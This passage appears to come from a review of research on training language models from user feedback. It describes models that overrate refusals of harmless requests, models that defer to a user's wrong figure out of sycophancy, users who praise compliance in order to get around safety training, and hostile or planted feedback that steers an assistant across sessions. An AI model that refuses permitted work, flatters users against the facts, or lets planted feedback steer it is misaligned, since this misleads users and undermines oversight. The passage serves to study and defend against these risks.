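The data included angry reactions to correct refusals of harmful requests. A language model found and corrected 572 of these, about 0.3% of the dataset. On a test where the right answer was to refuse, the smaller of the two reward models scored 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them. So few corrections probably had such a large effect because refusals are rare, which left the model few other examples to learn from. But on harmless requests that deserved a helpful answer, the model scored 72.0% with the corrections and 97.0% without them, so the corrections also made it overrate refusals.

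Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety training and encouraged it when it complied. Training a model to imitate praised answers would also reward this compliance, so Liu and colleagues used only criticism for training.

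Flattery is harder to filter out because the user may be sincere. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly trains a model to maximise the hidden reward of the user it is talking to, which is desirable if she prefers a formal tone but not if she prefers to hear that she is right.

Suppose a reader of the drug trial summary writes, "It was 400 patients", although the article gives the number as 4,000. Her remark changes little if the self-teacher follows the article, but if it follows her instead, the probability of "4,000" might fall from 95% to 30%. The advantage of "4,000" would then be log(0.30/0.95), or −1.15, and training would discourage the correct figure. In the WildChat experiments, Qwen3-8B's score on a broad test of knowledge didn't fall, but no user in that test insists on a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure whether the model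 became more deferential.

A hostile user could exploit the same mechanism. In another experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user wanted casual, concise answers for 250 exchanges and then wanted the opposite, and the model soon reversed its behaviour. This is useful when someone changes her mind, but it also means one person can quickly steer the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless from malicious feedback. Systems that store comments instead of training on them face a similar risk, since Tayal and colleagues report that planted feedback can shift an assistant's behaviour across later sessions.

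The evidence for the proposed defences is uneven. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest giving the self-teacher written principles for interpreting feedback, but they present this as an untested possibility. The filter used by Jin and colleagues removes many bad rewrites, but they tested it only on ordinary noise, not deliberate attacks. Training one shared model on many people's comments dilutes each person's influence, a protection that a personalised model lacks. Even in a shared model, a few hostile users could have a large effect on how it handles a kind of request that hardly anyone else comments on, as the 572 complaints about refusals did.
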